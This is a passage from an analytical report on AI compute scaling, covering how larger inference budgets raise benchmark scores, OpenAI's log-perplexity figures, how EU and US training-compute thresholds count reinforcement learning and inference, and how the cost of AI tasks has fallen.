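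Reasoning before each step stayed limited to 16,000 tokens, so the extra tokens mostly went to more steps, tool use and revisions rather than one very long chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain for each tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 research-level mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
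| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. By this measure, TerminalBench ranks near the top. Its gain in points looks small because testers already gave models almost as many tokens as AISI did. HealthBench scores hardly rose with more tokens. All six models reached a plateau within the usual budget, meaning that another tenfold increase would have added less than one point.

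McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On the first, a set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*.

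More tokens seem to help most when a model can test its work and try again. It can run a program or try to break into a computer system and see what happens, but it has no similar way to check medical advice. This matches what Villalobos and Atkinson found about answers that are easy to check.

The study probably overstates what an ordinary user would get from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25 points when the model learned whether its answer was right, but only nine when it didn't find out. The gains also varied a lot between models, and 12 problems are too few to draw strong conclusions about mathematics.

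*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reported less favourable results across ten leading models. Making a single attempt longer eventually stopped helping, and making several attempts had limited value because the models could not reliably pick out their correct answers. The study did not test methods that compress earlier text, such as the summaries AISI used, so some of the plateaus may reflect how models handle very long texts, which developers can improve, rather than a limit on what more compute can do.

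Newer models gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between generations into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts. It rose on all six of the benchmarks they analysed, often most on the hardest tasks.
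- Reliability is how often a model solves a task within its reach, and it rose on five of the six.
- Efficiency is how few tokens a model needs for a solution. It improved on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Older models tend to get stuck or repeat themselves when given more tokens, while newer ones can keep making progress, so training has made extra tokens more useful. Newer models also gained less from making separate attempts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when AISI split the token budget into ten short attempts instead of using it all on one.

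AISI's definition of reach is stricter than the one used in the debate about pass@k. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would almost never succeed twice in five attempts, so AISI would count the task as out of reach. Given 256 attempts, the same model would probably solve it at least once. Some of the new reach may therefore be greater reliability on tasks that older models could solve occasionally.

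The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimated the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A scenario writer who extends a trend measured at a small, fixed budget could therefore predict that dangerous abilities will arrive later than they actually do.

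Ord's view is consistent with the finding that larger budgets help, but it is harder to reconcile with progress at a fixed number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla plotted the average score of the ten best models at each budget for every half-year. The curves rose over time, and the budget at which scores peaked tended to grow, while the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend. So models got better at using a given number of tokens and could also use more of them. Training must have produced much of this improvement, but benchmark scores can't show whether it came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

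### OpenAI's figures for pretraining

Log-perplexity can in principle separate the two stages because it measures the base model. The log-perplexity series that OpenAI published in November 2026 is therefore the most direct evidence on whether pretraining had stopped improving models. The table also converts the figures to probabilities. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model assigns an average probability of about 40% to the token that comes next. This average is a geometric mean, and the conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do.

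| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | Little different from GPT-4 | |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

According to Mowshowitz, the fall became steep with GPT-5.3 in 2026. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so its figure is directly comparable.

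Log-perplexity changes slowly with compute. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the pretraining compute with unchanged methods. The calculation is rough, because their law describes web text rather than code and sets no minimum below which log-perplexity can't fall. OpenAI doesn't know the minimum for its own test either. Still, a gain of that size is large for one year, though small compared with Scharre's projection on current trends, which implies effective compute several thousand times GPT-4's by 2026. If the calculation is even roughly right, the return of pretraining did not make up for the years in which the figure barely moved.

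There are several reasons to doubt the series, and they affect different parts of it. A change of tokenizer could partly explain the flat part. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the earlier scores. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry about 5% more information and be harder to predict. A base model as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so a flat line could hide some real improvement. The tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026, which came long after the change.

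The choice of test data could affect the later part of the curve. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. A base model that had seen more code, or code in a similar style, would predict it better without improving as much at other things. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most, but acknowledged that it was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. He reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considers this possible but unlikely.

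Better prediction also doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common way to forecast performance from prediction error, which again uses an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, the same improvement in log-perplexity can bring a large gain on one task and almost none on another. Pretraining may have contributed a lot to the breakthrough in mathematics at 0.76, but OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning and allowing longer answers.

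Even with these doubts, the series is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining had ended. If the flat part of the series is real, Ord was largely right about the models OpenAI offered between 2023 and late 2025. Amodei and Epoch AI could still be right that training compute grew in those years, because that total includes reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI's base models stalled partly because the company chose not to make them larger. Mowshowitz treats it as an exception to the lack of progress, because OpenAI had made it much larger, and notes that it scores about the same as GPT-5.5. Larger pretraining runs seem to have kept producing better models when OpenAI paid for them. Developers had good reasons to neglect pretraining for a couple of years, since reasoning training offered far more improvement for the money and very large models cost more to run. Ord took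 the resulting stall for a lasting limit.

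## Whether training-compute thresholds still find the models that matter

A training-compute threshold applies legal requirements to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, or to the companies that make them. Since reasoning models arrived, how well a threshold works has depended on which kinds of compute the law counts and how much the other kinds can add to a model's capabilities.

### The argument over thresholds before o1

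Lawmakers wanted strict rules for the few models that might do serious harm, and they wanted to identify those models before release. Training compute suited both aims. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute before they start. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that compute is objective and that officials can verify it afterwards. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

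In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices, a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run $70 million. They argued that training compute tracks risk indirectly. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to make a model more dangerous. Because each of these links is loose, they called compute a very crude proxy for risk.

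They therefore proposed thresholds only as a first filter. Companies would report and test models above the threshold, and the results would determine which safeguards those models needed. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before fully assessing its risks.

A crude compute threshold does little harm if the duties it triggers are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of registration. A developer who has to register a harmless model loses very little, and the government learns who is building large models.

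In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed to many small models that did better than much larger ones, such as Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, which easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. She thought researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so lawmakers had no good reason to choose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. She also criticized the laws for not properly specifying how to count FLOP and for ignoring what a model could gain from inference compute.

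Her comparison of small and large models is weaker than it looks because it concerns parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if its developer uses twenty times as much text.

Her point about inference held up better. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but OpenAI released o1-preview only two months later. They knew that techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Epoch AI's later estimate for early reasoning models, about tenfold, falls within that range. A gain of this size matters a great deal to a threshold, since the American threshold is ten times the European one.

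Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published a few weeks after o1-preview, defended thresholds by arguing that without a filter every new model would need costly tests for dangerous abilities, which start-ups could not afford. To deal with models like o1, it suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference. A year later, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), researchers still disagreed about whether to keep thresholds, drop them or combine them with more direct measures of risk.

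### What each law counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, the training total includes all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This wording covers reinforcement learning, including the computation used to generate the model's answers during training.

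The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They aren't binding on companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they tell providers to count all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including compute for synthetic data. Compute used to answer customers' requests after release doesn't contribute to those updates.

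The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to indicate which models are general-purpose. It allows exceptions to this threshold in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold is covered.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its definition of this threshold did not list which stages of training counted. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

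California then passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. It also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

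New York's RAISE Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations too. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also set a minimum cost of $100 million and covered some models distilled from a model above that threshold. Lawmakers later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

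The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules issued in January 2025, put controls on certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before companies had to comply with its main provisions.

| Rule | Line | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Inference at deployment | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
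| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | In force |
| US executive order | 10^26 | Probably counts, as training | Unclear | Doesn't count | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | Not named | Doesn't count | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Probably counts, as in California | Unclear | Doesn't count | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Probably counts, as training | Never settled in practice | Doesn't count | Rescinded |

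Neither the European nor the American thresholds count inference at deployment. The European count does include inference during training when a developer uses it to make synthetic data, although *Beyond Training* describes both sets of thresholds as not addressing inference.

The European law also carries the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Companies have another year to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to EUbusiness.

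### How far longer answers can carry a model

No law in the table counts inference compute at deployment. Ord gave the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10^27. It would fall below every threshold in the table despite performing like a model that exceeds them all.

His rule of thumb nearly gives this result. Four factors of ten in inference compute are worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 factors of ten in pretraining compute, so the model would match one pretrained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But the rule holds only if performance keeps improving over that whole range, and Villalobos and Atkinson found that it often levels off much sooner. Their estimates differ for each kind of task.

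| Kind of task | Training compute that 10,000 times the inference can replace | Performance of the 10^24 model |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 ×, because of the plateau | Like 10^25 FLOP |
| Tasks with several steps of reasoning | About 100 ×, because of the plateau | Like 10^26 FLOP |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 100 to 1,600 × | Like 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

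Ord's example is therefore realistic only for tasks whose answers are easy to check. For ordinary language tasks, the model only just reaches the European threshold. Ruiloba Portilla's more recent exchange rate doesn't resolve this, because the groups of models he compared differed in token use by a factor of 14, far less than 10,000.

Some dangerous tasks are among those that benefit most from extra inference compute. In AISI's tests on short hacking tasks, models were still improving at 50 million tokens. If an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens, 10,000 times as much is 5 million tokens, well within the budgets AISI tested. A training-compute threshold might therefore miss a model that is dangerous at hacking, even if it catches all the models with the best general ability.

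Longer answers also help models above the threshold, so they may not change which models are best. A government can therefore still start with the models trained with the most compute when looking for where a new danger will probably appear first. It has less reason to use the threshold to judge which models are safe, since a model below it may gain the same dangerous ability through longer answers.

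### How reinforcement learning moves a model towards the line

Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for compute thresholds, provided the law counts it as training compute. The model in the first section's worked example took 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including its trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. That is just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a little more reinforcement learning would put the model over it.

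| Tokens of reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning, FLOP | Total training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 1 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 1.25 trillion | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 10 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 114 trillion | 9.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute about tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that pace, going from 1 to 1.25 trillion tokens would take less than two weeks. Reaching the American threshold is much harder, because the developer must spend ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

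The worked example also supports Hooker's complaint about how laws define FLOP. The simple formula leaves out attention, which would add about 40% to the compute for reinforcement learning if every answer ran to 50,000 tokens. Including it would bring the model with a trillion tokens to slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. Whether the presumption of systemic risk applies could therefore depend on how FLOP are counted. An error of a few per cent matters to a company whose model is close to the threshold, though it makes little difference for frontier models at ten times that level.

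Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws described performance as a function of it and measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be a burden. Fine-tuning also usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. Under their rule, the model in the worked example would stay at 9 × 10^24 FLOP no matter how much compute its developer used for reinforcement learning.

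Reasoning models soon undermined the argument that post-training was too small to matter. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4. If pretraining took roughly the same amount, as reports suggest, counting pretraining alone would miss half the total. The European and Californian definitions, which include post-training, therefore suit reasoning models better than the advice to leave it out.

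Training-compute thresholds would still miss some important models. DeepSeek's R1 was among the best reasoning models of early 2025, and anyone could download it. Epoch AI estimates that its pretraining and reinforcement learning together took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 39% of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and this estimate is probably high. A scenario writer who assumed that every model worth watching would be above that threshold would have left R1 out.

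### A better model from a smaller run

R1 came from a company that was catching up with the leaders. OpenAI's own models are harder to reconcile with the idea that the best models can be ranked by training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which at the time offered larger gains for the money.

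OpenAI has not published the figures, but if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, its training took roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 could have used a tenth of that and still exceeded the European threshold. But it could also have used less than 10^26 FLOP, in which case an American-style threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its stronger successor.

So training compute did not correctly rank two leading models from the same company, though a low threshold probably covered both. Epoch AI expected this exception to be temporary because OpenAI would eventually have to build larger models again to keep improving. The steep fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity in 2026 fits that expectation, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs rather than better methods.

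### More and more models above a fixed line

A threshold that covers both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 will also cover many lesser models as training compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. By April 2025, developers had released about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two trained with more than 10^26.

They assumed that compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year, with 40% going to training released models at first and 30% from 2027. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the size of the largest training run, the total number of models, and how many models would use nearly as much training compute as the largest.

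| Forecast | Line, FLOP | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The forecasts are fairly consistent. If the number of models grows at a steady rate between Epoch AI's two dates, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But they agree partly because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database leaves out many lesser-known models, so the true numbers could be higher. The numbers could also be lower if developers shift chips from training to generating long answers.

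Neither forecast predicts exactly how many models a law will cover, partly because some models will never reach the European market. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn an ordinary chatbot into a leading reasoning model without changing Epoch's count.

A fixed threshold that covered a handful of companies in 2023 could thus apply to well over a hundred models by 2028. One response is to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and expected about 14 to 16 new models a year to exceed it. Hooker similarly proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, along with an index combining several measures of risk.

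A threshold that rises as models get larger keeps the workload manageable, but it drops older models that may be as dangerous as ever. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they give smaller models the same abilities. Heim and Koessler discussed both pressures and noted that the right direction also depends on whether tests show existing models to be safe and how well society can defend itself. A scenario in which "the rules cover frontier models" therefore doesn't specify which models they will cover a few years later.

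### Proposed repairs

Testing models with more inference compute is the change that requires the least new law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ord, it requires developers to take inference compute into account. In AISI's hacking tests, a small token budget would have led testers to badly underestimate what a determined user could do.

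Such tests improve the assessment of models above the threshold, but a model below it won't be tested unless somebody has another reason to do so. The results also go out of date as developers find better ways to use inference. Heim and Koessler recommended testing improved versions periodically, which seems even more important now.

Ord suggested a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. The rules might cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus reasoning models above 10^24. He worried that this would complicate the law. By early 2026, the leading American companies had built reasoning into their main models, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly every important model, and regulators would have to deal with far more models than before.

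Officials could also designate models based on their capabilities. The AI Act already lets the Commission do this for models below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria in one of its annexes. Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow a switch to capability-based thresholds. Designation would be the most direct way to cover a model like R1, but officials have to notice the model and gather evidence first. They can't test a model's abilities until it exists, although they can know its training compute before training starts.

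Some versions of SB 1047 tried to make this automatic by also covering models that were about as capable as those above the compute threshold. Transformer called the clause "a bit of a fudge" but said a fast-moving industry sometimes needed one. Developers would still have to find out whether their models were similar enough, so the clause would bring back some of the testing that the threshold was meant to avoid.

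Regulating companies rather than individual models would reduce the need to decide which models count. Such rules could cover everything a large developer builds, including models it uses internally and never releases. Ord thought the possibility of rapid, secret progress inside companies might strengthen the case for this approach. SB 53 adopts it only in part, because a company's revenue matters only if the company has also trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A rule based on revenue alone could miss a very capable model built by a small or new company. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests considering company-based thresholds, as well as combinations of compute and test results.

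Another approach is to regulate inference. Transformer suggested adding deployment compute to the training total. This would not work well, because the total would grow with use, and a popular model would eventually exceed almost any threshold even if it were harmless. The compute used for each task is a better indicator of what a model can do, but it changes from one request to the next.

*Beyond Training* instead examines duties for the companies that run models. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict their use, including checks on a model's chain of thought, and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. The outlook is more promising than it was in 2024, but the technology alone doesn't make a reliable system of regulation. The ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, and they don't cover people who run open-weight models on their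 own machines. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

Pachocki proposed limits on log-perplexity for OpenAI and its competitors that would make further progress depend on a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring chains of thought. He expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be.

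Log-perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP, since it also reflects better algorithms and data. But companies use different test data, so regulators would need a common test before they could compare models. Like a count of pretraining compute alone, log-perplexity also misses what developers add after pretraining, so a threshold meant to cover reasoning models would need another measure for those additions.

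## Whether advanced AI became expensive to run

Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model, which users pay for. This compute affects who can afford a new ability and how many copies of a model a company can run. Before o1, most scenario writers assumed it would be small, and whether they were right depends on which cost they meant.

### Four measures of cost

People who argue about the cost of AI often mean different things by it:

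- Price per token is what a company charges for a unit of text, usually quoted in dollars per million tokens.
- Tokens per task is how much text the model has to process or write to do a piece of work.
- Cost per completed task at fixed ability is the least anyone has to pay for a result of a given quality. It falls if tokens get cheaper or if a model needs fewer of them.
- Cost of the best available result is what a user pays for the highest quality on offer at the time, which keeps rising.

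At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent and a 50,000-token chain of thought costs 50 cents. If the price per token halves, the chain of thought still costs 25 cents, fifty times what the short answer cost before. If the model succeeds half the time, a user who can recognise a wrong answer needs two attempts on average, which doubles the average cost of a completed task.

The price per token can rise while the same work gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost about three times as much as one of o4-mini's.

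### ARC-AGI-1 from December 2024 to 2026

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tested a preview version of o3 on 100 puzzles that it had kept off the internet. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results at two settings, and ARC Prize has since changed its cost estimates.

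| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle at $60 per million tokens (December 2024) | $20 | $3,400 |
| At $600 per million (March 2025) | $200 | $34,000 |
| At $80 per million (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

The first price was about $60 per million tokens, based on a figure in Willison (2024), *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, of $6,677 for 111 million tokens on a separate set of 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize did not initially publish a cost for the larger setting. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a premium version of o1, which was ten times higher. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that this raised the estimate for the larger setting from about $3,000 per puzzle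 to possibly $30,000. ARC Prize later adopted the much lower price of o3-pro.

All three prices are stand-ins, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. The token counts did not change, and they show that the extra expense came from the number of attempts. An attempt took about 56,000 tokens at either setting, close to the long answer in the example above, but the larger setting made 171 times as many attempts. It scored 12 percentage points higher.

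ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. At the latest prices, o3 cost five times as much as a person at the smaller setting and 900 times as much at the larger one. Customers could not buy that performance, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to The Decoder, it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July. Gemini beat o3's best score at about 1/9,000 of the cost per puzzle, and at about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. It also cost about a fiftieth as much as o3's smaller setting.

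This cost probably fell faster than the cost of AI work in general. By December 2024, a large collection of low-compute programs entered in a public competition could already score 81% on a private set of these puzzles, so the test did not require expensive reasoning. Developers also had over a year to improve at a well-known kind of puzzle, and OpenAI had trained the preview of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Still, ARC Prize predicted in December 2024 that these abilities would compete with human work on cost fairly soon, and for this task they did.

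### Why studies of falling prices disagree

One benchmark can't establish a general trend, so researchers have tried to measure the trend across many models. Their estimates of how much costs fall each year range from less than half to a factor of a thousand, mainly because the researchers measure different costs.

The highest estimates of how fast AI became cheaper are based on price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found that prices fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000 per year, depending on the performance level. But a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. Epoch AI later called the study less than ideal evidence for this reason, and because developers may have tuned cheap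 models to the benchmarks.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied prices by the tokens each model used. They recovered old prices from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took token counts from Epoch AI. They then kept only models that offered a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones, and fitted this equation for each benchmark:

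log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which allows for the S-shaped relation between scores and compute. The coefficient c measures how the cost of reaching the same score changes over time. On GPQA Diamond, the estimated cost falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of mock AIME problems, the factor is 11.7. For software engineering it is 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the interval includes no fall.

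Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the cost of matching the old record falls tenfold, while the new record costs ten times what the old one originally did. The estimate for records rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

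On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. Higher spending made much less difference to progress in mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helped more with those tasks, which would fit the earlier evidence that it works best where a program can check the answers.

Roodman (2026), in the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, examines five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53^4, or about 8%, of what it was, a thirteenfold fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method is to find the cheapest way of reaching that score at each date.

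*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports, for example, that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents per question with a model OpenAI released in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna by mid-2026. The article calls the earlier model o3, but the release date matches o3-mini.

Costs fell unevenly. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* describes some tasks whose cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. It also reports that the decline slowed from 66% per quarter to 32% two years later. At those rates, costs would fall about 75-fold and 5-fold a year, so a scenario writer should not extend the thirteenfold average far into the future.

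Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower figure by measuring price changes across the whole market, as an official inflation index would. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores, and used a regression to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that only followed each model's own price would have shown a fall of 7%, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

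Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. In November 2026 he withdrew the result he had published in August, because the data didn't show whether the price had risen or fallen. The website that supplied his token counts had measured them only once, in the summer of 2026, and he had applied them to every earlier month. The three versions of his index showed the price rising 36% a year, rising 120% and falling 38%, and all three uncertainty intervals included zero change. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI report, so they can't be used to test its findings.

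| Source | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's study of token prices | Price per token at a given score | Falls 10 to 1,000 × |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given score, among the best-value models | Falls 5 to 10 × |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of the highest score | Rises 3 to 18 × |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | Falls 13 × |
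| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | Falls 1.7 × |
| Zhu | Price per completed task, adjusted for capability | Unclear |

Part of the gap between Roodman's and Zhu's estimates comes from averaging. Zhu gave every model on sale equal weight, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. But even the lowest price per token among fairly capable models fell only 37% to 57% a year in his data. Buyers probably saved more by switching to models that needed fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example. The two estimates also cover different periods, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

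The studies that measure the price of completing a task are the most relevant to scenarios about what AI can do at a given date and price. They suggest that this price falls by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year on benchmarks. The decline for ordinary work is less certain and could be slower.

### Where Ord and Epoch AI part

Ord expected the recurring cost of long answers to be a lasting burden on AI progress. He compared models on METR's tasks and found that they had become more expensive to run as they took on longer work.

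In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often take more steps and that the first system able to do something new may be expensive. But every model in Ord's comparison had been among the best when it came out, so the comparison could not measure how much the price of the same ability fell afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that this price falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate, or $10,000 and then $2,000 at the slower rate.

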